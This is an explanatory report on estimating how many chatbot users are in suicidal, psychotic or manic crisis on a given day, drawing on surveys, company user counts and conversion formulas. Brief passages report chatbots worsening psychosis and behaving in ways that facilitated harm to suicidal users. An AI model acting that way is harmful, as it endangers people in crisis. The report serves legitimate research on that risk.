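# Estimating how many chatbot users are in acute psychiatric crisis on any day

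## What is being counted: people in crisis, signs of crisis and conversations

Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for schoolwork, code, recipes and advice, and on any given day some of them are suicidal, psychotic or manic. To estimate how many, researchers can use psychiatric epidemiology, the study of how common mental illness is in a population, and the conversation records that chatbot companies hold.

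The published shares are small but represent many people. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites that share alongside an estimate of 800 million weekly users. Multiplying the two gives about 1.2 million people a week.

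That still leaves open how many ChatGPT users are in crisis today. The 1.2 million figure covers one week and one company's product, and it includes signs of suicide risk but not of psychosis or mania. It also counts people whose messages looked like a crisis, which is a different group from people who were in one. Writers easily lose track of these distinctions. *AI in Psychotherapy*, a review, starts from 900 million weekly users and 2.4 billion messages. It estimates that 12 million messages show signs of suicidal ideation or intent and 2.4 million show signs of psychosis or mania, but its own inputs give 1.2 million and 240,000 messages. It also describes the 1.3 million users it counts as showing "explicit or implicit" ideation or intent, when OpenAI's share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent.

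### What counts as a crisis

SAMHSA, the US agency for mental health and substance use services, defines two terms in *Model Definitions for Behavioral Health Emergency, Crisis, and Crisis-Related Services* (2025). A "behavioral health crisis" is any experience of stress, symptoms, substance use or trauma that harms, or could harm, a person's wellbeing, safety or ability to function, as judged by the person or by a parent or caregiver. A "behavioral health emergency" is potentially life-threatening and may end in serious harm or grave disability unless someone intervenes fast. The crisis definition is much broader, and includes a student who cannot face an exam if the student considers that a crisis. This is sensible for a hotline that wants to turn nobody away, but close to useless for a count, because the total depends on how people describe themselves.

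Researchers who study chatbots have mostly defined crisis broadly. Ajmani and colleagues collected written testimony from 53 US adults whose emotional state had overwhelmed their usual ways of coping. They chose this definition over a diagnostic one to keep to their participants' own language. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) requires a crisis to be acute and time-sensitive, and sorts messages into six categories: suicidal thoughts, self-injury, panic, thoughts of violence, trouble with drugs or alcohol, and reckless behaviour. A panic attack in a classroom counts as a crisis. The paper has no category for psychosis or mania, although OpenAI chose those two as its non-suicidal emergencies.

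A narrow definition of acute psychiatric crisis covers states that need prompt help, namely suicidal planning or intent, active psychosis, and mania. It suits a headcount because clinicians already have thresholds for these states. However, it leaves out panic, drug withdrawal and self-injury without a wish to die, some of which need help just as quickly, so the count understates how many people need urgent support.

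For suicide the best-known thresholds come from the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a short series of questions about thoughts and actions. CHOP's *Definition of Types of Suicidal Ideation and Behavior*, a guide from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reproduces its five levels of suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of ending one's life:

1. a wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up;
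2. general thoughts of killing oneself, with no method, intent or plan;
3. thoughts that include a method, but no plan and no intent to act;
4. some intent to act, without a specific plan;
5. a plan at least partly worked out, with some intent to carry it out.

Suicidal behaviour has a separate scale, which runs from preparation, through attempts that the person or someone else stops, to actual attempts. An actual attempt requires some wish to die but does not have to cause injury. Self-injury without suicidal intent is not on either scale.

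It makes sense to count people as in crisis if they are at level 4 or above, or if they are preparing for or attempting suicide. *The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011), which tested the scale in three multisite studies of adolescents and adults, found higher odds of a suicide attempt during the study among participants who started at the two highest levels. *Assessment of acute and non-acute suicide crisis symptoms*, a Korean validation study of the scale's screening version, uses the same cutoff, classifying scores of 4 or more as high risk.

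Other sources define these categories differently, which matters when comparing a survey figure with a chatbot figure. *Definitions*, from the CDC, the US public health agency, includes planning a suicide in "suicidal ideation", so a rate for ideation may include people at the highest Columbia level alongside many at much lower levels. The Columbia scale has no level for a person who has a plan but no intent to carry it out, while a rule worded as "planning or intent", like OpenAI's, includes that person.

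Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. *Understanding Psychosis*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), lists its typical signs as delusions (false beliefs, such as that people on television are sending special messages) and hallucinations (hearing or seeing what others do not). The definition of crisis includes psychosis only when it is active. Someone with schizophrenia whose symptoms have gone is therefore not counted, while someone delusional from sleep deprivation or a prescription drug is, with or without a psychiatric diagnosis. As a result, diagnosis rates include some people who are not in crisis and miss others who are.

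Mania is an episode of abnormally raised or irritable mood and energy, often with little sleep and grandiose ideas. According to NIMH's *Bipolar Disorder*, a manic episode lasts most of the day for at least seven days, or is severe enough to need hospital care. Hypomania, the milder form, does not count as a crisis here. The seven-day rule is hard to apply in a daily count because nobody can know on the third day of an episode whether it will last seven. Severe mania can cause delusions of fame or special powers, and severe depression can also cause delusions, so one person can be psychotic and manic, or psychotic and suicidal, at the same time. Adding separate totals for the three states counts such people twice.

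### Four quantities that share a name

Even after everyone agrees on what a crisis is, "how many chatbot users are in crisis today" can mean any of these:

- the people in crisis who use a chatbot that day, whatever they type;
- the people whose messages that day show the crisis;
- the conversations, or the single messages, in which it shows;
- the people whom the chatbot made worse.

A person in crisis may reveal it to a chatbot while hiding it from the people around them. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. She later died. Her conversations contained signs of crisis that no clinician knew about and that a survey interviewer might also have missed.

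A person can also be in crisis without their messages showing it. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of mental health patients at a Tennessee medical centre for mentions of AI. Among patients with a psychotic-disorder diagnosis, they found 17 whose recorded use was neutral, such as asking ChatGPT for recipes. If any of those patients were psychotic at the time, their messages may not have shown it. People may also not know that they are in crisis. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, criticise safety tests for often treating crises as discrete, easily identified exchanges, possibly on the assumption that users recognise their own state. The disclosure share is the fraction of people in crisis and using a chatbot on a given day whose messages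 show the crisis. It is probably well below one, and it may differ between suicidal intent and mania.

Signs of crisis can also appear when the user is not in crisis, as when a novelist drafts a scene or a worried friend asks what to say. The result depends heavily on how strictly researchers screen out such material. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied two definitions of a mental health conversation to the same 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. The strict definition required an identifiable real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, and 1,317 conversations (0.21%) met it. The loose definition required only that mental health come up, and 30,394 (4.90%) met it. The 23-fold difference comes entirely from the definition, though neither figure is a count of crises, since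 most of the content is much milder.

Counting conversations or messages is also a poor way to count people. If a user sends 200 messages in a week and three mention suicide, that user counts fully towards the share of users showing signs of crisis, but only 1.5% of their messages count towards the share of messages. One person may open a dozen conversations about a bad week, while another may return to a single conversation for months.

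A count of users in crisis doesn't measure whether chatbots harm them. Saying that a chatbot made someone worse means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the person had talked to somebody else, or to nobody. Most people in the count may have been in crisis before they opened the app. A million suicidal users could be talking to a chatbot that helps nearly all of them or to one that does terrible damage. In a survey by Varadarajan and colleagues of 202 adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support, the benefits were broadly shared, but those with suicidal ideation in the past year described more AI behaviour that facilitated harm.

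Not everyone harmed by chatbot use was in crisis beforehand. Bergson and colleagues classified 28 patients, out of 215,712 who received mental health care, as having chatbot use that worsened psychosis. In three of the 28, they judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person. They write that their figure of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07% of weekly users showing possible signs of psychosis or mania. It is hard to see how, because their figure covers patients over more than three years whose clinicians happened to record a link with a chatbot, while OpenAI's covers users in a single week whose messages showed possible signs from any cause. They also acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, which draws on press reports, describes at least three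 suicides or suicide attempts in which family or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed. Such cases show that the question is serious, but they cannot yield a rate because they have no denominator.

### The vocabulary of the estimates

*Prevalence* is the share of a group in a given state during a stated window. SAMHSA cites a national survey in which 5% of US adults, or 12.8 million people, had serious thoughts of suicide in 2023. *Incidence* is the rate at which new episodes begin. NIMH estimates that between 15 and 100 people per 100,000 develop psychosis each year. Longer episodes raise prevalence relative to incidence. People commonly have psychotic symptoms for more than a year before they receive treatment, so the number who are psychotic today can exceed the number who will become psychotic this year.

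The *time window* is the period over which someone counts as a case. A person whose only crisis of the year lasts two days in March counts toward that year's prevalence, but toward daily prevalence on only two days. One questionnaire can use different windows for different questions. The Korean study, for example, used the Columbia screener to ask about suicidal thoughts over the past month and preparations for suicide over the past three months. *Active users* are also counted over a window. Someone who opens ChatGPT only on Tuesdays is a weekly active user every week but a daily active user one day in seven. Someone with two accounts may be counted twice.

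The remaining terms describe a *classifier*, a program that labels conversations by whether they show a given sign. McBain and colleagues built one to detect mental health content in general and checked it against human reviewers on 370 conversations. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a classifier flags; theirs was 87%, so it missed about 13 in every 100. *Specificity* is the share of other conversations that it correctly leaves unflagged; theirs was 95%, so it wrongly flagged about 5 in every 100. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged conversations that are true cases; theirs was 67%, so about a third of the flags were false alarms. Positive predictive value falls as the sign being detected becomes rarer, which is why detection error matters so much for crises.

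### Two routes to a daily number

One route starts from surveys of the general population and works towards the chatbot:

> people showing a crisis today = users today × daily crisis prevalence × selection factor × disclosure share

The *selection factor* is how much more or less common crisis is among that day's chatbot users than in the population surveyed. It would be 2 if crisis were twice as common among users, and below 1 if people in crisis tended to avoid chatbots. To take invented round numbers, 100 million users, a daily prevalence of 0.1% and a selection factor of 1.5 give 150,000 people in crisis. If the disclosure share is 20%, 30,000 of them show it in their messages. Suicidal crisis, psychosis and mania need separate calculations because they differ in prevalence and in how they show. The total then has to be corrected for people counted in more than one category.

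The other route starts from conversation records:

> people showing a crisis today = weekly users × flagged share × average days flagged ÷ 7, corrected for detection error

Here the *flagged share* is the fraction of the week's users whom a classifier flags at least once, and the *average days flagged* is the average number of days that week on which a flagged user shows signs of crisis. Dividing by seven converts the week's total person-days into a daily average. The average days flagged is unpublished, and it can change the result by up to a factor of seven. If each of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate showed signs on only one day, the daily average would be about 171,000, and if they all showed signs on all seven days, it would be 1.2 million. Neither figure is corrected for detection error.

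Both formulas estimate the number of people whose messages show a crisis, so their results are comparable if they cover the same services and use the same definition. To estimate how many people in crisis used a chatbot that day, whether or not their messages showed it, leave the disclosure share out of the survey formula or divide the log formula's result by it. The disclosure share has to come from outside the logs, because a suicidal person who asks only for a recipe looks the same there as anyone else asking for one.

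## Turning yearly survey rates into the share of people in crisis on one day

The survey formula uses the share of people in crisis on a single day, but most large surveys cover the past twelve months. Converting a yearly rate into a single-day share requires assumptions about how long a crisis lasts and how often it comes back. These assumptions affect the estimate more than the choice of survey does.

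### What people report about the past year

The main US source is the National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH), which more than 60,000 people answered in 2025. According to its sponsor, SAMHSA (2026), 5.3% of adults had serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, 1.8% made a plan and 0.9% attempted suicide. Among 12- to 17-year-olds the rates were 10.3%, 5.1% and 2.9%.

The rate for plans comes closest to "suicidal planning or intent", but the match is loose. According to SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026), the question is whether the person made a plan to kill themselves, not whether they meant to carry it out. The rate therefore includes people who made a plan without intending to act on it, and leaves out people who intended to kill themselves but had no plan.

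*Suicidal Thoughts and Knowing Someone Who Died by Suicide Among Adults*, which uses a separate online survey of 7,046 US adults in late 2023, also puts past-year suicidal thoughts at 5.3%. For teenagers, the surveys differ much more. In the CDC's 2023 Youth Risk Behavior Survey, which high-school students fill in at school, 20.4% had seriously considered suicide in the past year, 16.4% had made a plan and 9.5% had attempted it. The rates for plans and attempts are more than three times the NSDUH's. High-school students are older on average than 12- to 17-year-olds, and teenage rates fell between 2021 and 2025, but neither seems enough to explain a gap that large. Teenagers may be less candid at home than in a classroom, which could explain part of it. The NSDUH also lets them answer "I'm not sure" or "I don't want to answer". On its new question about self-harm without suicidal intent, 11.2%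 said yes, but another 5.6% declined to answer and 2.9% were unsure.

Surveys in England and Germany found rates similar to those for US adults. *Suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and non-suicidal self-harm*, by Butt, Randall and colleagues, uses 6,912 first-round interviews from NHS England's *Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey 2023/4*. It estimates that 6.7% of people aged 16 to 74 had suicidal thoughts in the past year and 1.0% made an attempt (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 1.4%). The English question is broader than the NSDUH's, because it asks about thoughts of taking your life "even though you would not actually do it", while the NSDUH asks whether people "seriously thought" about suicide. In Germany, *Suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts among adults in Germany*, by Gonzalez-Alvarez, Talamo and colleagues (2026), found rates of 6.0% for serious thoughts and 0.6% for attempts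 among 27,102 adults.

Data are sparse elsewhere. *Life time suicidal thoughts in an urban community in Hanoi, Vietnam* covers 2,260 people, of whom 74 (3.3%) had suicidal thoughts in the past year, 12 made a plan and three made an attempt. Three attempts are too few to estimate a national rate, let alone a rate for the many countries with no survey. Surveys covering several countries may ask a different question. In *Patterns of Suicide Ideation Across Eight Countries in Four Continents*, a study from the COVID-19 pandemic, about a quarter of respondents reported thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves in the past two weeks. Between 3.6% and 4.4% had them nearly every day. A two-week rate cannot exceed a yearly rate for the same thing in the same population, so most of that quarter must come from the broader wording, the pandemic or the sample.

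The number of people who attempt suicide can also be estimated from deaths, but a global estimate made this way could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Gonzalez-Alvarez and colleagues cite more than 720,000 suicides a year worldwide, or about 2,000 a day, and a common estimate that 10 to 20 people attempt suicide for each one who dies. That would mean 7 to 14 million people attempt suicide each year. However, their own survey puts the number of German adults with an attempt in the past year at about 399,000, compared with 10,372 registered deaths, a ratio of 38 to 1. Either the usual ratio is too low, at least for Germany, or people report as attempts some things that clinicians would not.

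### From a year to a day

Suppose 2% of people report making a suicide plan in the past year, close to the US adult rate. Dividing by 365 gives 0.0055%, which is the right daily share only if each of those people was in crisis on exactly one day. Anyone whose crisis lasted a week was in crisis on at least seven days, but dividing by 365 counts only one of those days.

A better conversion starts with new episodes. Let λ (lambda) be the incidence per person per day, and let each episode last L days. An episode overlaps a window of w days if it begins during the window or in the L days before the window opens. The relevant starting times therefore cover L + w days, and for a rare state the share of people affected at some time in the window is about

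> share affected = λ(L + w)

The survey gives the share of people affected over 365 days, so we can calculate λ. If each affected person has one seven-day episode, λ is 0.02 ÷ (7 + 365), or about 0.000054 per day. Multiplying λ by 7 + 1 gives 0.043% of people affected on a given day, and multiplying it by 7 + 7 gives 0.075% in a given week. The daily figure is about eight times the yearly share divided by 365.

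The table repeats the calculation for other episode lengths. In the last column, each person has four separate episodes in the year instead of one, which multiplies the daily share by four.

| Length of each episode | Affected on a given day | Affected in a given week | Affected on a given day, with four episodes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.011% | 0.044% | 0.044% |
| 7 days | 0.043% | 0.075% | 0.17% |
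| 30 days | 0.16% | 0.19% | 0.63% |

The same 2% can therefore mean anything from about one person in 9,000 to one in 160 on a given day. If episodes last one day, four times as many people are affected in a week as on a single day, but if they last thirty days, the two figures are nearly the same.

All these cases follow from a simpler rule:

> average daily share = yearly share × average number of days affected ÷ 365

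The average includes only people who had a crisis that year, and a day counts if they were in crisis for any part of it. The rule holds whether those days are consecutive or scattered through the year. It gives the share of people in crisis on an average day, but the share varies by date. *Suicidality and mood*, based on a large online sample, found that suicidal thinking peaked in December and was strongest late at night and in the early morning.

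A British survey from 2000 gives a rough upper limit on how many days suicidal thoughts last. Interviewers asked adults aged 16 to 74 when they had last thought about suicide. About 4% had done so in the past year and less than 0.5% in the past week, according to Community Care's *One in six considers suicide*. The weekly figure is less than an eighth of the yearly one, so people who had suicidal thoughts that year had them in fewer than 6.5 weeks on average. If each person had a single episode, the average episode lasted less than about 44 days.

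If the same ratio held for plans, a 2% yearly rate would mean less than 0.25% in a given week. The daily share can't be higher than the weekly one, so this would rule out the 0.63% in the bottom corner of the table. The 0.25% limit is uncertain, because people who make a plan may be suicidal for more of the year than people who have only thought about suicide.

### How quickly suicidal thoughts rise and fall

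Yearly surveys cannot show how long an episode lasts. Researchers have tried to measure this with ecological momentary assessment, which prompts people on their phones several times a day to rate how they feel at that moment. The most detailed evidence comes from *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which followed 105 adults for 42 days and collected 20,255 responses. Participants rated their desire and their intent to kill themselves "right now" from 0 to 10. Ordinary prompts came hours apart, but participants also received bursts of prompts every ten minutes for an hour.

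Periods of elevated suicidal desire or intent were short. Among participants who had suicidal intent only occasionally, the median episode lasted about 1.1 hours. Among those who had suicidal desire only occasionally, it lasted about two hours. A statistical model of movement between levels estimated that people stayed at the highest level of intent for an average of 2.9 hours. These estimates depend heavily on how often researchers ask. With only the ordinary prompts, the researchers would have estimated that severe desire lasted 9.5 hours, but including the bursts of more frequent prompts lowered the estimate to 1.4 hours. Of the 31 people who ever gave a high-risk answer, meaning intent of 8 or more, six did so only during a burst.

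Putting two hours into the formula as L gives too low a share of people in crisis on a given day, because the phone studies also show that episodes recur. If each affected person had one two-hour episode a year, a 2% yearly rate would put 0.006% of people in crisis on a given day and about 0.0005% at any given moment. But someone with a two-hour spike of intent on each of 26 days adds as much to the daily count as someone whose crisis lasts 26 days without a break. Short spikes therefore reduce the number of people in crisis at any given moment much more than the number in crisis at some point in the day.

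There is also a clinical reason to treat a series of spikes as one crisis. A person who has a plan and feels strong intent every few evenings still needs help on the calm mornings in between. The episode then runs from the first spike to the last, and L is days or weeks. A count of messages may come closer to measuring the spikes alone, if people mention suicide mainly when the urge is strong. Researchers should state which definition of L they use, because the two measure different things.

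How many days does a suicidal person spend in this state over a year? The evidence varies enormously with the people studied:

- In *Exploration-Exploitation and Suicidal Behavior in Borderline Personality Disorder and Depression*, 84 people with borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by unstable emotions and relationships, completed 21 days of prompts. They had suicidal thoughts on 7% of days on average, equivalent to 26 days a year. The median was only 2%, and the range ran from 0% to 94%.
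- *Characteristics of Suicidal Patients Who Engaged in Suicide-Related Internet Use* surveyed UK patients who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Of the 677 who gave details, 74.9% had them at least once a week and 31.6% daily or almost daily.
- Layrón Folgado, Conchado Peiró and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory Analysis of Suicidal Ideation in Spanish College Students*, enrolled 737 students and asked them up to 14 times over six months about the past week. Only 28 (3.8%) ever reported suicidal thoughts, against the 10% or so that the researchers expected. By the twelfth round only 44 students were still answering, so the true share was probably higher.

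The mean and median in the first study differ because a few people with near-constant thoughts account for a large part of all the affected days. These people therefore make up a larger share of those in crisis on any one day than of those who had a crisis at some time in the year.

Clinical samples probably overstate the number of days for everyone else. Coppersmith and colleagues recruited only people who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week, and about two thirds of them had attempted suicide before. In the general population, many suicidal people are never patients. SAMHSA's *Mental Health Treatment among Adults Who Had Serious Thoughts of Suicide* (2026) reports that 50.3% of adults with such thoughts received any mental health treatment in the past year. The clinical studies also mostly measure suicidal thoughts, which are more common than plans or intent and seem to last longer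 than intent.

For US adults, a yearly rate of 1.8% for plans gives a daily share of about 0.01% if the crisis lasts one day, 0.04% if it lasts a week and 0.14% if it lasts a month. A week is a reasonable middle value, but it is a convention and no phone study has measured it. The true figure could be three or four times higher or lower. For 12- to 17-year-olds, the daily shares for the same three lengths are 0.03%, 0.11% and 0.40%.

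### Psychosis and mania

Psychosis has to be estimated separately because it often lasts months or years. It also needs a different kind of survey, since many people with psychosis don't recognise it. *Psychotic Disorder*, by Brown, Liubertiene and colleagues, describes a two-stage method used in England. Interviewers first screened people for signs such as antipsychotic medication, a stay on a psychiatric ward or hearing voices. Clinically trained interviewers then examined as many of those who screened positive as they could. Only 37.1% of the people identified as having had a psychotic disorder in the past year thought they had ever had one.

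This method gave a past-year prevalence of 0.4% in 2023/4, based on only 16 confirmed cases. Pooling the data with the 2007 and 2014 surveys gave 0.5%, with a confidence interval of 0.4% to 0.7%. The most useful figures for converting a yearly rate to a daily one come from a 2018 meta-analysis by Moreno-Küstner and colleagues, which Brown and colleagues cite. It found a median prevalence of 4.30 per 1,000 people over twelve months and 3.89 per 1,000 at a single point in time. The number of cases on any given day is therefore about nine tenths of the yearly number, and dividing the yearly figure by 365 would understate the daily one by a factor of about 330.

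Not all of these people are actively psychotic today, so 0.39% is closer to an upper limit than a best estimate for schizophrenia and related disorders. However, the English survey excludes some psychosis, including psychosis caused by dementia.

Incidence gives a lower bound on the share of people with active psychosis on any day. NIMH gives a range of 15 to 100 new cases per 100,000 people a year. If a first episode lasts one year, between 0.015% and 0.1% of people are in a first episode on any day. This excludes relapses and people whose symptoms never fully clear. A daily share of 0.1% to 0.3% for active psychosis fits both limits, but choosing a range within them is a matter of judgement.

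On these figures, more people are actively psychotic on an average day than are planning suicide, even though several times as many adults make a suicide plan over a year. The two groups also overlap. In *Analyzing Trends in Suicidal Thoughts Among Patients With Psychosis in India*, 14 outpatients completed 3,253 phone surveys over about 11 months and reported suicidal thoughts in 521 (16%). That figure includes suicidal thoughts at any level, so the overlap with suicidal planning or intent is presumably smaller.

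The evidence is weakest for mania. NatCen's *Mental Health in England* (2026) reports that 1.9% of adults screened positive for bipolar disorder in 2023/4 (2.0% in 2014), but most people with bipolar disorder are not manic on most days. If those 1.9% spent an average of one week a year in a manic episode, about 0.04% of adults would be manic on a given day. At four weeks, the share would be about 0.15%. Both durations are guesses, but the lower figure seems safer because some of the people who screened positive will have only hypomania, which is milder, or no bipolar disorder at all.

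### Errors in the surveys

People under-report suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and the English survey shows roughly by how much. Interviewers asked aloud about suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and self-harm, and most participants later answered similar questions privately on a laptop. Among women aged 16 to 24, 25.7% told an interviewer that they had ever harmed themselves without suicidal intent. Adding the private answers raised this to 31.7%, nearly a quarter more. Butt and colleagues use only the spoken answers for their 6.7% and 1.0%, to keep them comparable with earlier years, so both rates are probably too low. Even private answers miss some people. In the UK patient survey, 15.5% of those asked had never disclosed their suicidal thoughts to anyone.

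Surveys also leave out some of the people most likely to be in crisis. The NSDUH excludes homeless people outside shelters, residents of jails, psychiatric institutions and nursing homes, and military personnel on active duty. The English and German surveys cover only private households. The effect on a national rate is probably modest because these groups are small. If 1% of the population is missing and has ten times the survey's rate, the true overall rate is 9% higher than the survey's. The omission could matter more for psychosis, because people who are severely ill are more likely to be in hospital. Non-response can also distort the rates. In England, only 276 of the 678 people who screened positive for possible psychosis took the clinical examination. The researchers weighted the results to allow for this, but weighting can't fully correct for people who refused because they were unwell.

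Survey respondents may forget a crisis that lasted two hours, which lowers the yearly rate, or wrongly place one from fourteen months ago within the past year, which raises it. *Association Between Suicidal Ideation and Negative Affect*, a phone study of high-risk outpatients in Madrid, gives recall bias as one reason for asking people in the moment. Forgetting probably affects brief episodes most. Because each of these adds few days in crisis, missing them lowers the daily share less than the yearly rate.

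The uncertainty about duration is larger than any of these errors. Correcting for under-reporting might raise the adult figures by a quarter or even double them, but assuming that episodes last thirty days instead of one multiplies the daily share by 14.

### Emergency visits and helplines as a check

Suicide attempts are the easiest part of the estimate to check because each attempt is a single event, so dividing the yearly count by 365 gives nearly the right daily figure. The NSDUH rates correspond to 2.3 million US adults and 738,000 adolescents with at least one attempt in the past year. That is at least 8,300 people on an average day, or about 0.003% of the population aged 12 and over. An estimate of daily suicidal crisis based on the same survey is too low if it falls below this level.

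Hospitals see only some of these people. In the German survey, 41.5% of adults who had ever attempted suicide had contact with a hospital because of their latest attempt, and 53.8% had no contact with a hospital, a helpline or the police. If the German share applied in the United States, about 3,500 people a day would reach a hospital because of an attempt. In England, Butt and colleagues found that only 20.9% had sought help from a hospital or emergency service after their latest attempt. Estimating attempts from emergency visits would therefore require multiplying the visits by between 2.4 and 4.8, and the result would still exclude people who had a plan but made no attempt.

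Emergency records are more useful for checking trends. The Jed Foundation's *New Data on Teen and Young Adult Mental Health* notes that emergency visits for suspected suicide attempts among 12- to 17-year-olds fell overall between 2021 and 2025, as did the NSDUH rates for that age group. But the visits rose between 2024 and 2025.

Contacts with 988, the US crisis line for calls, texts and online messages, are harder to interpret. One person may contact it many times, some people contact it because they are worried about a friend, and many callers are distressed but not suicidal. Most people who attempt suicide may never contact a helpline. In England, 9.0% of women and 2.7% of men who had attempted suicide sought help from one after their latest attempt, so each woman who did represents about 11 women who had attempted suicide, and each man about 37 men. Contacts may also rise only because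 more people have heard of the number.

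## How many people use chatbots each day, and how many do so in crisis

The daily shares from the surveys describe whole populations. To apply them to chatbot users, we also need to know how many people use a chatbot on a given day and whether people in crisis are more or less likely than everyone else to do so. The number of daily users is uncertain by about a factor of two. The relative likelihood is harder to estimate because the most detailed study of suicidal users recruited only people who already turned to AI for support.

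### The companies' counts

ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users. Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, gave that figure in November, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports that more than 100 million of them pay. CTV News reported 900 million weekly users in late February, so the number has grown by a third in under a year. Multiplying last year's crisis share by this year's users assumes that new users are in crisis as often as earlier users were.

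The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, from October 2026, is the most convenient collection of figures for the other large services. It combines company announcements with estimates from Sensor Tower, a market research firm that uses the same method for every app.

| Service | Users | Window | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | week | OpenAI, November 2026 |
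| Gemini | 1 billion | month | Google, 2026 |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | month | Meta, May 2025 |
| Claude | 245 million | month | Sensor Tower, May 2026 |
| Grok | 117 million | month | SpaceX filing, March 2026 |

The sum of these figures, nearly 3.6 billion, is meaningless because one row covers a week and the others a month, and a monthly count includes people who opened the app once. The same person can also appear in several rows. Someone who uses ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI is counted three times. If daily figures were available for every service, the number of different people would lie between the largest figure and the sum. Only a survey asking people about every service they use could narrow that range.

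Companies and outside analysts also count users differently. Google announced 900 million monthly Gemini users in May 2026, while Sensor Tower estimated 662 million for the same month. Gemini and Meta AI are built into products that people already had, so people can easily use them briefly or by accident. SpaceX does not explain in its filing how it counts people who use Grok inside the social network X. Anthropic publishes no user count for Claude. The table also leaves out companion apps such as Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and Chinese services such as Doubao and DeepSeek. Companion apps may matter more than their size suggests, because their purpose is conversation.

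The simplest approach is to estimate daily users for ChatGPT alone and treat the result as a minimum for all chatbots. OpenAI's data on signs of crisis also come from ChatGPT, so the survey estimate and the log estimate will cover the same service. ChatGPT also probably accounts for most of the time people spend with chatbots. When it had 900 million weekly users, OpenAI claimed that people spent four times as long in ChatGPT as in all other AI apps combined, which would be 80% of the total. It also claimed that they spent four times as long in ChatGPT as in the next largest app. Both claims can be true only if the next largest app accounts for nearly all the remaining time, so the figures are rough at best.

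### From weekly users to daily users

The ratio of daily to weekly users equals the average number of days a week that a weekly user is active, divided by seven. So 1.2 billion weekly users could mean anything from 171 million users a day, if each is active one day a week, to 1.2 billion, if each is active every day. Two American surveys help narrow this range.

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 64% of 13- to 17-year-olds had ever used a chatbot and 28% used one daily. At most 64% of teenagers can be weekly users, so at least 44% of teenage weekly users (28/64) are active on a typical day. The true share is higher, because some of the 64% had tried a chatbot once and stopped, and some less regular users are also active on any given day.

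The other survey covers adults but only one kind of use. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues asked 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 on how many days in a typical week they used AI tools to discuss or deal with mental health concerns. Of the 638 who did so, 67% said one or two days and 8.3% said every day. Depending on where people fall within the answer bands, the average is between 2.0 and 3.4 days, so 28% to 49% of them do this on a given day. They presumably use chatbots for other things on other days, so the share who use one for any purpose on a given day would be higher.

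A ratio of 0.4 to 0.7 fits both surveys and gives 480 million to 840 million daily ChatGPT users. A ratio of 0.5 gives 600 million, but the choice of 0.5 is a guess. Most ChatGPT users live outside the United States and may use it more or less often than Americans do. The ratio may also be changing. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people use ChatGPT more often the longer they have had it, which raises the ratio over time, but rapid growth keeps adding new users who don't yet use it as often.

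### What the selection factor measures

The selection factor can be written in two ways:

> selection factor = share of today's users who are in crisis ÷ share of the population in crisis
>
> = share of people in crisis who use a chatbot today ÷ share of the population who do

The two lines are equal because both compare the number of people who are in crisis and using a chatbot with the number we would expect if crisis and chatbot use were unrelated. Researchers can therefore make this comparison by asking users whether they are in crisis or by asking people in crisis whether they use chatbots.

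The second line also limits how large the selection factor can be, because at most 100% of people in crisis can use a chatbot on a given day. At least 28% of US teenagers use one on a typical day, so the factor for that group cannot be higher than about 3.6. In a country where only 5% of people use one each day, it could in principle reach 20. As chatbots spread, the factor has to move towards 1, because a group that includes nearly everyone cannot differ much from the population.

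Age is the most obvious way users might differ from the general population. Suicidal planning is more common among teenagers than adults, so a young user base should contain more people in crisis, though not many more. Suppose that a fifth of the population is young, that young people are in crisis three times as often as everyone else, and that they are twice as likely to use a chatbot that day. One third of users would then be young, and crisis would be only 1.2 times as common among users as in the population. These numbers are invented, but the assumed differences are large, and age alone still does not double the count.

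The real age pattern is also less simple. Among 12- to 21-year-olds, McBain and colleagues found that those aged 18 to 21 were the most likely to have asked a chatbot for mental health advice (24.1%). Ueda and colleagues found that adults in their thirties were more likely to use AI for mental health than those in their twenties, while adults in their forties were about as likely as those in their twenties.

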